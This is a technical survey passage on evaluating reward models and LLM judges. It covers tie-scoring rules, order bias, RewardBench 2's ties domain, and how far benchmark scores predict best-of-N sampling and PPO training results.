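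A judge that gives every answer a 7 provides no information about which answer is correct, and its score on best-of-4 items depends entirely on how ties are counted. It scores 0 if a tie counts as a failure, 25 percent (the same as random guessing) if the tied answers share the credit, and 100 percent if a tie for first place counts as a pass.

A scoring script can easily produce the 100 percent by accident. According to *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), the correct answer in RewardBench 2 always comes first in the data. Common functions for finding the largest number in a list return the first one if several are equal. A script that uses such a function without checking for ties would therefore pass every item on which the correct answer ties for the top score.

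Ties matter more as k grows, because each extra wrong answer may tie with the correct one. For example, a hypothetical judge scores each answer independently as either 9 or 7. A correct answer has a 70 percent chance of getting a 9, and a wrong answer has a 30 percent chance.

| Answers per item | Ties fail | Credit shared | Tie for first passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.0% | 70.0% | 91.0% |
| 4 | 24.0% | 46.9% | 80.3% |
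| 10 | 2.8% | 22.8% | 71.2% |

If ties count as failures, the judge passes an item with k answers only when it gives the correct answer a 9 and all the others a 7, which has probability 0.7^k. On best-of-4 items, the judge therefore scores slightly below the chance baseline of 25 percent, even though its marks are informative. The 1/k baseline assumes no ties. If ties count as failures, marks drawn at random from 1 to 10 pass only 20 percent of best-of-4 items and 6 percent of ten-answer items.

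Some testers leave ties out of the calculation, which favors models that tie on the hard pairs. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that score videos, reports results on pairs with ties counted as wrong and with ties left out. Leaving them out moves VisionReward, which ties on 21 percent of pairs, from seventh of nine models to second. PickScore, which almost never ties, drops from second to fifth. With half credit for ties, VisionReward would score about 67 percent and come sixth or seventh.

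### How much of the judges' weakness comes from the rule

RewardMATH, which has nine wrong solutions per problem, counts ties as failures. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that most judges outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero because they gave all the solutions the same mark. RewardBench 2 gives partial credit when judges rate the answers and the correct one ties for first, with 0.5 for a two-way tie, 0.33 for a three-way tie and 0.25 for a four-way tie.

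If the correct answer ties for first on a share T of the items, and each item has k answers, sharing the credit adds between T/k and T/2 to the score. A judge that scores zero on ten-answer items when ties count as wrong could therefore score anywhere from 0 to 50 percent with shared credit. A judge that gives all ten solutions the same mark would get only 10 percent, the chance baseline. Counting ties as wrong therefore explains why such judges fell below chance on RewardMATH, but it doesn't explain why they failed to rise above it.

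A score near zero is more misleading for a judge that can distinguish some answers. On ten-answer items, the invented judge scores 2.8 percent if ties count as failures and 22.8 percent, over twice the chance baseline, if tied answers share the credit. Adding a random decimal to each of its marks would raise its expected score from the first figure to the second without improving its judgment.

Counting ties as failures can distort comparisons between ways of using a judge. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* uses this rule and compares a single mark per answer with marks from several calls. Averaging several marks reduces random variation, but it also breaks ties, so part of any improvement could come from the tie rule.

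*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) provides some evidence of how much useful information tied marks hide. Its reward model, ReVeR, first checks each answer against pass-or-fail rules, then uses graded marks from 0 to 100 to separate answers that pass the same number of rules. About 41 percent of pairs tied on the rules. In those pairs, the better answer got the higher graded mark 58 to 59 percent of the time, only 8 or 9 percentage points above chance.

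Liu and Wang also trained the part of the system that writes the criteria, rewarding it only when the better answer got a strictly higher score. On one set of chat prompts, ties fell from 3.5 to 0.9 percent of pairs, but accuracy also fell slightly, from 52.7 to 52.3 percent, even though ties counted as errors. The training replaced many pass-or-fail rules with graded criteria, which decided pairs less accurately.

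Ties are rare overall on RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues. A Stanford collection of item-level results from the benchmark covers 188 models and 1,824 items, and about 2 percent of the results are fractions, which indicate ties. Counting those ties as failures would lower the average score by only 0.5 to 1 point. The effect on an individual language model judge could be much larger, because ordinary reward models produce few of the ties.

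### Rating each answer or choosing among four

Malik and colleagues tested judges in two ways. In the rating method, the judge sees one answer at a time and gives it a mark from 1 to 10. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) uses a typical rating prompt, which asks for a short explanation before the mark. In the choosing method, the judge reads all four answers and picks the best one, so ties can't occur. Choosing is the default in the benchmark's code, published by the research institute Ai2.

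For each judge, Malik and colleagues report the better of the two results, since nobody has settled on the best way to prompt a judge. This biases the reported scores upward. Even if both methods are equally good, random error will make one look better, and the published score is always the luckier one. If both results have standard error σ and their errors have correlation r, the expected excess is

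σ · √((1 − r)/π).

For a judge with scores like those of LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, the five best-of-4 domains contribute a standard error of about 0.9 points to the overall score. The excess is about 0.5 points if the errors are independent and 0.4 if their correlation is 0.5. Picking the better method separately for each domain would roughly double the excess.

That advantage is small, but models ranked next to each other are often less than a point apart, and ordinary reward models get only one attempt. A tester could remove the bias by choosing the method on half of the items and reporting the score on the other half.

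If one method is truly several points better, the reported score is almost unbiased for that method. But a developer who uses the judge with the other method should expect a lower score. For example, a developer who needs a separate score for every answer during training can't just ask the judge to name the best of four.

A judge can also lose points without misjudging anything if its provider's safety filter blocks the prompt. Malik and colleagues note that this may have happened with some of the safety prompts.

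### Order effects

The order of the answers may influence judges that see several at once. *BayesJudge* (2026) compares three judges on pairs of summaries, presenting each pair in both orders. The table covers the comparisons in which swapping the order changed the verdict.

| Judge | Verdict changed | Chose the second answer both times | Chose the first answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 794 | 1 |
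| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 273 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 68 | 38 |

The remaining cases followed neither pattern. All three judges leaned toward the second answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 most strongly.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found the opposite for GPT-4o-mini. The judge chose the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.024). For GPT-4.1-mini the figure was 17 of 29, which could easily be chance. The sample is small, but the contrast with *BayesJudge* suggests that the direction of the bias depends on the task or the prompt as well as on the judge. A fixed adjustment for each judge therefore can't correct for it.

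The evidence on longer lists also varies by task. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) had judges rank randomly ordered texts by humor or persuasiveness. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters ranked the first text last in 73 percent of cases in one setting and 4 percent in another. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the figure ranged from 13 to 39 percent. If each list had five texts, chance would give 20 percent.

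Suppose a judge automatically picks the first answer on 20 percent of best-of-4 items and chooses correctly on 80 percent of the others. It scores 84 percent if the tester leaves the correct answer first, as in the RewardBench 2 data, and 69 percent if the tester shuffles the answers. A judge with the same bias toward the last answer would score 64 percent without shuffling and 69 percent with it. Shuffling makes the comparison between the two judges fair, but each still makes the mistakes its bias causes.

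Presenting each pair in both orders exposes the bias but produces more ties. On RewardBench 2, *Open Rubric System* (2026) compares the correct answer with each wrong one in both orders. The correct answer wins the item if it beats every wrong answer and loses if any wrong answer beats it. Otherwise the item is a tie. If each comparison had an independent 20 percent chance of the two orders disagreeing, only 51 percent of best-of-4 items and 13 percent of ten-answer items would have no disagreements.

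Rating each answer separately avoids this problem, but Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) show in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that judges then favor scores in particular positions on the list of possible scores. When a prompt asks for scores on several criteria, the order of the criteria also changes the results. For most models, a few random reorderings were enough to reduce the error caused by the order of the scores.

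### Items with several correct answers

In the test items discussed so far, a tie between answers is a problem because only one of them is correct. The ties domain of RewardBench 2 tests prompts with several correct answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and a reward model should score them all above the wrong answers without strongly preferring any of them.

Let c_high and c_low be the highest and lowest scores among the correct answers, and w_high the highest score among the wrong ones. The rule has two conditions:

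accuracy: c_low > w_high

margin: c_low − w_high > c_high − c_low.

The accuracy condition requires every correct answer to score higher than every wrong one. The margin condition requires the score gap between correct and wrong answers to exceed the spread among the correct answers. Malik and colleagues combine the two into a weighted score, but their paper doesn't give the weights.

Here is how the conditions work with three correct colors and one wrong one:

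| Red | Green | Violet | Brown (wrong) | Gap | Spread | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | both |
| 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | accuracy only |
| 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 | neither |

The spread can't be negative, so an item that meets the margin condition always meets the accuracy condition too.

If red scores far above green, a policy trained on the scores may learn to answer "red" every time. The margin condition therefore requires a stronger incentive to be correct than to favor one correct answer.

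Unlike the rules for the other five domains, this one depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Multiplying all the scores by 10 doesn't change the result, but replacing each score s with e^s can. In the first row of the table, the gap would become 6.5 and the spread 9.1, so the item would no longer meet the margin condition. The answers would stay in the same order, so the result on any best-of-k item would not change.

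Random scores almost never succeed when there are many answers. With seven correct colors and seven wrong ones, they meet the accuracy condition on average once in 3,432 attempts. If the chance score for the whole domain is close to zero, random guessing averages about 21 percent on RewardBench 2 rather than 25.

Whole-number ratings can help here, because a judge that gives every correct color a 10 and every wrong one a 9 or less meets both conditions perfectly. Some of these prompts have more than 20 answers, so Ai2's code always uses the rating method for this domain, even when the judge chooses among four answers in the other domains. A judge's overall score can therefore combine results from two methods.

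Six of the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list are judges. They average 82.3 on ties, compared with 78.9 for the other 15, but the judges' scores range from 67.2 to 90.6, so coarse marks evidently don't guarantee a good score on ties.

Instructions to the judge can make a large difference. In *Auto-Rubric* (2025), written criteria raised Qwen3-32B from 56.9 to 82.4 percent on ties, a far larger gain than in any other domain. *Reflective Context Learning* (2026) gives its judge an initial prompt that advises keeping the scores of correct answers close together and leaving larger gaps between correct and wrong ones. This advice is nearly the benchmark's scoring rule, so a good result with such a prompt may partly reflect knowledge of that rule.

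Ties can also be useful in training. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), a judge reads all the solutions to a problem that have passed a correctness check and sorts them into tiers. Each solution gets one point for every solution it beats and half a point for every tie, and its total is divided by the number of other solutions. If A comes first, B and C tie, and D comes last, they score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The method then subtracts the average score, so if all the solutions tie, none gets extra reward.

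### Scoring all the answers in one pass

A reward model can also see all the answers together and still return a separate decimal score for each. *You Only Judge Once* introduces such a model for prompts with images or video. It joins the prompt and all the answers into one sequence, with a marker between answers, and computes a score from the model's internal state at the end of each answer. Training minimizes

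−log( e^r(best) / (e^r(1) + … + e^r(N)) ),

where r(best) is the score of the best answer and N is the number of answers. With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry penalty. With more, it trains the model directly to score the best answer above all the others, as a best-of-k item requires. About 35 percent of the training examples had more than two answers.

On average over six benchmarks, joint scoring raised accuracy from 54.0 to 64.8 percent with Molmo2-4B as the base model, and from 63.0 to 65.1 with Qwen3-VL-4B. Four of the benchmarks use pairs and two use best-of-4 items, so the averages can be split by format:

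| Base model | Format | Answers scored separately | Answers scored together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | pairs | 61% | 72% |
| Molmo2-4B | best-of-4 | 39% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | pairs | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | best-of-4 | 45% | 53% |

Qwen's whole gain from joint scoring comes from the best-of-4 items. Joint scoring did worse on three of the four pair benchmarks with Qwen. These results would make sense if joint scoring mainly helped with picking the best of several answers, but Molmo improved about equally on pairs and best-of-4 items.

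The joint model differs from the separate model in two ways. It takes the other answers as input when it scores one, and it is trained on whole lists instead of pairs. A model that scored answers separately but was trained on lists with the same penalty would show how much each difference contributes.

With joint scoring, the order of the answers can again affect their scores. The model processes text from left to right, so the first answer's score can't depend on the other answers, while the last answer's score can depend on all of them. The researchers shuffled the answers during training to discourage bias toward any position.

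A joint model may change its scores when a distractor is removed, so a tester can't calculate the result on smaller items from the ranks in a larger one and has to run the model again for every k. These runs are quick, since scoring four answers in one pass was up to 3.9 times faster than scoring them separately.

### One benchmark name, several tests

Papers that report RewardBench 2 scores often use different items, methods and tie rules. *Diffusion Reward Models* describes all six domains and 1,865 items, but other papers leave out the ties domain.

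| Work | Items | Method | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 1,865 in six domains | for judges, the better of rating and choosing | share the credit |
| *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* | 1,753 in five domains | rates each answer from 1 to 10 | fail |
| *Beyond Rubrics* | 1,263 in five domains | chooses one of four | cannot occur |
| Liu and Wang | precise instructions and focus only | scores each answer separately | fail |

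Dropping the ties domain can reverse a ranking. In Malik and colleagues' results, their own 70-billion-parameter reward model leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 76.1 to 75.4, but without ties Claude leads by 77.0 to 73.6.

The averaging method also affects the scores. *Auto-Rubric* keeps all six domains and reports that its criteria raised Qwen3-32B from 75.6 to 82.3 overall. Those figures match the share of all 1,865 items passed, whereas the official average gives each domain equal weight and would be 70.9 before and 79.4 after. The gain would be larger, 8.5 points instead of 6.7, because the small ties domain would count for more, but the final score would be almost 3 points lower.

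The same model can score differently in different papers, even within one domain. On precise instructions, RRM-7B scores 10.0 percent in Liu and Wang's table and 20.6 percent in *Beyond Rubrics*. RM-R1-7B, built on Qwen2.5, scores 20.6 percent in the first and 36.7 percent in the second. The larger RRM-32B scores about the same in both, at 34.4 and 35.0 percent.

*Beyond Rubrics* tests on only 60 of the 160 items, which could explain part of the difference, but the method may explain more. A judge that guesses separately in three comparisons passes half as many items as one that guesses once among four answers. Changing the method alone could therefore roughly halve a weak judge's score, which would fit the result for RRM-7B.

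## Studies of use: whether best-of-k scores predict results

Developers use benchmarks to avoid trying every reward model in their own system. To check whether RewardBench 2 can replace such trials, Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models for best-of-N sampling. One policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each prompt. Each reward model scored all 16, and the researchers graded only the answer it scored highest.

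The prompts came from seven existing tests: GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), HumanEval+ (programming), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning problems), PopQA (factual questions), IFEval (instructions that a program can check) and AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests). Across the 113 reward models, the average result on the seven tests had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. The 95 percent interval would be 0.82 to 0.91 if the models were independent, but many share a base model or training data, so the true uncertainty is larger.

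The link is weaker for some domains and some tests. Scores on the factuality items predicted the average result best, and scores on the mathematics items predicted mathematics and programming results especially well. The focus and ties domains predicted less, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the seven tests not measuring those skills directly. Results on IFEval and PopQA were less closely linked to the benchmark, but also to the other tests. A developer who cares about one task therefore can't assume that the figure of 0.87 applies to it.

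### Why a weak model wrote the answers

Tulu 3 8B SFT is an early version of the Tulu model, trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. Malik and colleagues also tried the finished Tulu 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but found them too good for the experiment because more of their 16 answers were correct, so the reward model's choice mattered less.

Suppose 95 percent of a policy's answers to every prompt are correct. Picking at random then scores 95 percent and a perfect reward model scores about 100, so all useful reward models score within five points of each other. On 500 prompts, each score would have a standard error of about one point. If half the answers are correct, the range is 50 points. The researchers saw signs of this narrowing. With the weak policy, a reward model that did well on one test usually did well on the others, but with the stronger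 policies this pattern disappeared.

The choice makes sense for measuring reward models, but it limits how far the 0.87 applies, because the policy often fails at these tasks. If a policy already solves most of its prompts, the differences between reward models should be smaller and the link with the benchmark weaker. Harder prompts would restore the mix of right and wrong answers, so the difficulty of the tasks for the policy probably matters more than the policy's general strength.

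### Pairs and best-of-4 items on the same reward models

To tell whether the four-answer format is responsible for RewardBench 2's correlation of 0.87, we need the same reward models' scores on pairs. Malik and colleagues publish such scores for 17 reward models, along with the models' results in best-of-16 sampling. The table gives the correlations calculated from those figures, first for all 17 models and then without the three that the researchers deliberately made poor.

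| Benchmark | Format | All 17 | Without the poor three |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | pairs | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| RewardBench 2 | mostly best-of-4 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| RM-Bench | averaged pairs | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human preferences | pairs | 0.99 | 0.88 |

With all 17 models included, every benchmark appears to predict results very well, and the original RewardBench does slightly better than its successor. The three poor models inflate these figures, as they did the correlation between the two benchmarks. Two of them are far worse than the rest on every benchmark and in best-of-16 sampling.

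Among the 14 ordinary models, RewardBench 2 scores correlate better with best-of-16 results than RewardBench scores do. Williams's test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the difference, but it assumes the models are independent, and these are closely related. Most of the gap comes from two reward models trained only on the Skywork preference data. They score 88.3 and 87.1 on RewardBench, close to the top, but 50.0 and 49.2 in best-of-16 sampling, close to the bottom of the ordinary models. Without those two, the correlations are 0.80 for RewardBench and 0.86 for RewardBench 2.

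The Skywork data were selected from existing preference collections to produce high scores on existing benchmarks. This suggests that RewardBench 2 benefited mainly from new prompts that nobody had tuned for. A new set of answer pairs might have helped as much. RM-Bench and the human preference part of PPE both compare two answers at a time, and both track best-of-16 results more closely than RewardBench 2 does on these 14 models.

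The order of the four benchmarks is very uncertain, since the 95 percent interval for the 0.65 figure runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. But these figures give no evidence that a benchmark needs three wrong answers per item to predict best-of-N results.

Among the 14 ordinary models, an extra 10 points on RewardBench 2 goes with about 2.4 extra points in best-of-16 sampling, but a typical model scores almost 2 points above or below this trend. For example, two models that score 68.0 and 67.1 on RewardBench 2 score 53.8 and 50.0, respectively, in best-of-16 sampling.

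### What an item shares with best-of-N sampling

There is still a good theoretical reason to prefer best-of-k items when the reward model will be used for best-of-N sampling. Both depend on which answer scores highest, so one badly overrated wrong answer is enough to spoil the result.

The two invented reward models described earlier both win 80 percent of pairs, but they pass 80 and 51 percent of best-of-4 items. The first gets every comparison wrong on a fifth of the prompts and makes no mistakes on the rest. The second scores a fifth of all wrong answers, spread evenly over the prompts, above every correct one. If a policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, eight of them correct, the first model picks a correct answer 80 percent of the time. The second does so only when it overrates none of the eight wrong answers, which happens 17 percent of the time. The model that performs better here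 also scores higher on the best-of-4 test, although the two models score the same on pairs.

The advantage depends on the reward models making different kinds of errors. If they differ mainly in how well they separate correct answers from wrong ones, both formats rank them the same way. Malik and colleagues trained their 17 models from similar base models on only two sources of preference data, so the models' errors may be too alike for the format to matter.

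A test item also differs from actual use because it has only one correct answer. Under the normal model, a reward model with a separation of 1 passes 55 percent of best-of-4 items. When choosing among 16 sampled answers, it would pick a correct one about 88 percent of the time if eight were correct and 26 percent if only one was. A best-of-k score can therefore help rank reward models for a given use, but their success rate depends heavily on how often the policy produces correct answers.

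### RMB's lists and pairs

Zhou and colleagues compared the two formats directly, with more policies but fewer reward models. Each reward model chose the best of five answers. In some runs one policy wrote all five, and in others five small language models of similar ability wrote one each. They graded the chosen answers with four tests: MixEval, which has questions with known answers; MixEval-Hard, its harder version; Arena-Hard, which has difficult requests from users; and AdvBench, which tests whether a model resists harmful requests. They used different policies for different tests because a reward model's choice doesn't affect the result when the answers are all good or all bad.

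The ranking of the reward models in use generally correlated more strongly with their rankings on RMB's lists than with those on RMB's pairs, and it correlated poorly with their ranking on RewardBench. The lists contain three to six answers each, so they resemble the choice among five answers even more closely than a best-of-4 item resembles a choice among 16.

This is the best direct support for the format from a study of use, but it is modest. Zhou and colleagues left judges out of this check and included only eight ordinary reward models. With eight, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so small differences between the formats could easily be due to chance. Lists do better across several tests and policies, but every comparison uses the same few reward models, so the repetitions add less evidence than they seem to. The lists and pairs also don't contain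 the same comparisons.

RewardBench's poor result mostly agrees with the data from Malik and colleagues, where its correlation was 0.95 with deliberately poor models included and 0.43 without them. RewardBench scores can separate working reward models from broken ones, but they are much less useful for choosing among good ones.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to improve the prediction by giving less weight to pairs with doubtful labels. Two large language models compared each pair ten times, and pairs with more consistent verdicts counted more. The weighting did not raise the correlation with results in use. The researchers suspect it favored pairs that are easy for large models, which would make the test less demanding.

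### RewardMATH and optimized policies

*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports a strong positive correlation between a reward model's RewardMATH score and how much it improved a policy's accuracy on mathematics tests. The correlation was weak for RewardBench scores. Reward models with higher RewardMATH scores were also less prone to overoptimization, while some that scored high on RewardBench, such as Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, often became overoptimized quickly.

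RewardMATH differs from RewardBench in the number of wrong solutions and, as *AceMath* points out, in the style of the correct ones, which GPT-4 rewrote for RewardMATH. To separate the effects of these two changes, the RewardMATH researchers mixed correct and wrong solutions from the two benchmarks. They concluded that matching the style of the solutions and comparing against several wrong ones both matter.

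In Kim and colleagues' later MATH500 experiment, rewriting the human solutions improved the prediction of overoptimization far more than adding wrong answers did. Most of RewardMATH's advantage over RewardBench therefore probably comes from the style of its correct solutions, and a smaller part from its extra wrong ones.

### A good selector with a low benchmark score

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, October 2026) provides a clear case of a benchmark predicting results in the wrong direction. The researchers built small reward models to score answers about images. Each is a single layer that reads the internal state of a frozen Qwen3-VL model. They first trained such layers to score a real image caption above an altered copy, such as one in which a red fence has become blue.

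They then trained another version on the policies' own mistakes. The policies, two sizes of Qwen3-VL, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and simple automatic checks marked the answers right or wrong. The researchers trained the new version on 3,462 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same prompt.

For captions, the measure of success is CHAIR, which here is the share of captions that mention an object absent from the image. The results in the table are averages over two sets of captioning prompts and two policies.

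| How the caption was chosen | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|
| The policy's default answer | 37% |
| Best of 16, reward model trained on altered captions (8B) | 40% |
| Best of 16, reward model trained on the policy's mistakes (2B) | 32% |
| Best possible choice among the 16 | 8% |

Of the three models, the version trained on the policy's mistakes was the best selector, improving on the default answer by 5.1 points (95 percent interval, 3.1 to 7.1). But it scored lowest on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs, with 61.5 percent, compared with 66.9 percent for the 2B model and 68.2 percent for the 8B model trained on altered captions.

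Li and colleagues attribute this to the comparisons each reward model was trained on. Benchmark pairs contrast answers from other language models, with errors that annotators or test builders selected. In best-of-N sampling, the reward model must tell one policy's good answers from its bad ones. About 70 percent of the new training pairs came from question answering, so the model trained on them also saw few examples from some of the benchmark's other categories.

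One limit of this case is that CHAIR supplied both the training labels for captions and the final measure. When the researchers removed all the training pairs from one of the two captioning sets and tested on that set, the improvement was still 4.1 points, with an interval of 1.1 to 6.9. Another limit is that the result shows only that the chosen captions mention fewer absent objects, and they could be worse in other ways. On the reasoning part of another benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench 2, the same model scored 53.9 percent and the one it replaced scored 53.3, a difference well within the error.

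Question answering also reversed the benchmark ranking. On hard questions where the larger policy was often confidently wrong, the 2B reward model trained on altered captions chose a correct answer 77.6 percent of the time, compared with 74.0 percent for the 8B version, which scores higher on VL-RewardBench. Majority voting reached 66.8 percent. On two other sets of questions, where agreement among the answers was a good sign of correctness, voting beat a reward model trained on altered captions by 1.4 to 3.8 points. The reliability of the policy's most common answer mattered more than the reward model's benchmark score.

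These benchmarks consist of pairs, so the results don't show that best-of-k items would have failed too. But adding more wrong answers from other language models would not have addressed the cause that Li and colleagues propose. To address it, a builder would need to take the wrong answers from the policy that the reward model will score. Pairs do sometimes predict results. Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlated above 0.9 with best-of-N results on a test of college-level questions with images.

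### PPO training with 17 reward models

Best-of-N sampling is the use most like a best-of-k item. PPO is less like one, and its results are different. Malik and colleagues used each of the 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, then averaged each trained policy's scores over nine tests. Before PPO, the model scores 54.1. A version of Tulu trained by direct preference optimization on the preference data used for many of the reward models scores 60.3.

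| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base model, training data includes Tulu preferences | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu base model, Skywork preferences only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base model | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

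The nine reward models in the first row have benchmark scores that span almost 19 points, but the policies trained against them with PPO score within 1.2 points of each other. Two of the nine have the same listed base model, data, learning rate and number of training passes, yet their policies differ by 0.8 points, so most of the 1.2-point range could be chance. The reward model with the best PPO result in the whole study, 60.7, scores only 55.5 on RewardBench 2.

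This flatness may come partly from how the researchers chose the results. They tried various settings for each reward model and reported the best version of the policy saved during training. If a weaker reward model causes overoptimization late in training, the reported results don't show it. A developer who can test the policy often and stop in time would also avoid that problem, but one who trains for a fixed period might see larger differences between reward models.

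The Llama-based reward models have the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but they work poorly in PPO. The highest-scoring one gets 72.6 on RewardBench 2 but improved the policy by only 0.4 points. A Tulu-based reward model trained on the same preference data, with the same learning rate and number of passes, improved it by 6.3 points. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker penalty on divergence and found the same gap.

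The mismatch caused this damage even though the two base models, Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, started from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training. The experiment didn't include less closely related models, such as Qwen, because PPO is harder to set up when the reward model and the policy split text into tokens differently.

Training prompts also matter, though less. The two reward models trained only on Skywork data had no training prompts like those in the PPO run, and their policies finished about 2 to 3 points behind the policies in the first row.

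These mismatches affect both benchmark formats. The table gives each RewardBench version's correlation with the PPO results, again calculated from the published scores.

| Reward models included | RewardBench (pairs) | RewardBench 2 (mostly best-of-4) |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Without the poor three | −0.81 | −0.72 |
| The nine Tulu-based models in the first row above | −0.10 | −0.26 |

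The strong negative correlations arise because the reward models that suit this policy least happen to have the highest benchmark scores, not because good scores harm training. Among the nine that do suit it, neither benchmark predicts results. Both are useful only for avoiding very bad reward models, and the pair version does that at least as well as the best-of-k version.

Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers who plan to use PPO to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own base model. Using the downloaded reward model itself is safer for best-of-N sampling than for PPO.

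### Score variance

The Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the policy that PPO started from, yet they failed in training. They can evidently pick out this policy's good answers, at least on the seven tests, so poor ranking of its answers at the start of training is unlikely to have caused this failure.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* offers one possible explanation. It shows that training also depends on reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model's scores are for the answers that a policy is likely to write. For one prompt, it equals

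½ × average of (r(A) − r(B))²,

where A and B are two answers drawn independently from the policy. The researchers first put all the reward models on a common scale, because otherwise doubling every score would quadruple the variance.

If the likely answers all get nearly the same score, the policy changes slowly during training. The paper proves, for an idealized form of training in very small steps, that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the average variance of the scores to the power −1/3. A variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer, regardless of how accurately the reward model ranks the answers.

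The researchers used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true standard in an experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. They compared five trained reward models with a copy of ArmoRM that ranked every answer correctly but compressed the differences between scores. One of the five ranked only 66 percent of pairs of the policy's answers correctly, but the variance of its scores was 0.63, compared with 0.11 for the compressed copy. The policy improved considerably faster with this less accurate model. For the first couple of passes through the data, an imperfect reward model worked better than the true standard, although long training with an imperfect one can lead to overoptimization.

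After one pass, the true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from six reward models, including the compressed copy, which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is not necessarily typical. The more general finding is that accuracy and variance both matter.

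Variance also depends on the policy. In a second experiment, the researchers trained several policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that gave the greatest true improvement differed from policy to policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised the scores it gave the most, but because it was inaccurate, the true quality of the answers did not rise as much.

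Malik and colleagues cite this work but don't report the variance of their 17 reward models, so low variance is only a possible cause of the Llama results. Reward model errors on the new kinds of answers that a policy writes later in training could also explain them.

Best-of-k items can't detect low variance in a reward model's scores, however many distractors they have, because compressing the scores of all the likely answers changes neither their order nor any item's result. In RewardBench 2, only the ties domain uses the sizes of the gaps between scores, and it compares those gaps with each other within a prompt, for answers that the builders chose. A developer can measure the variance directly by sampling answers from the policy and scoring them, which requires no correct answers or labels.
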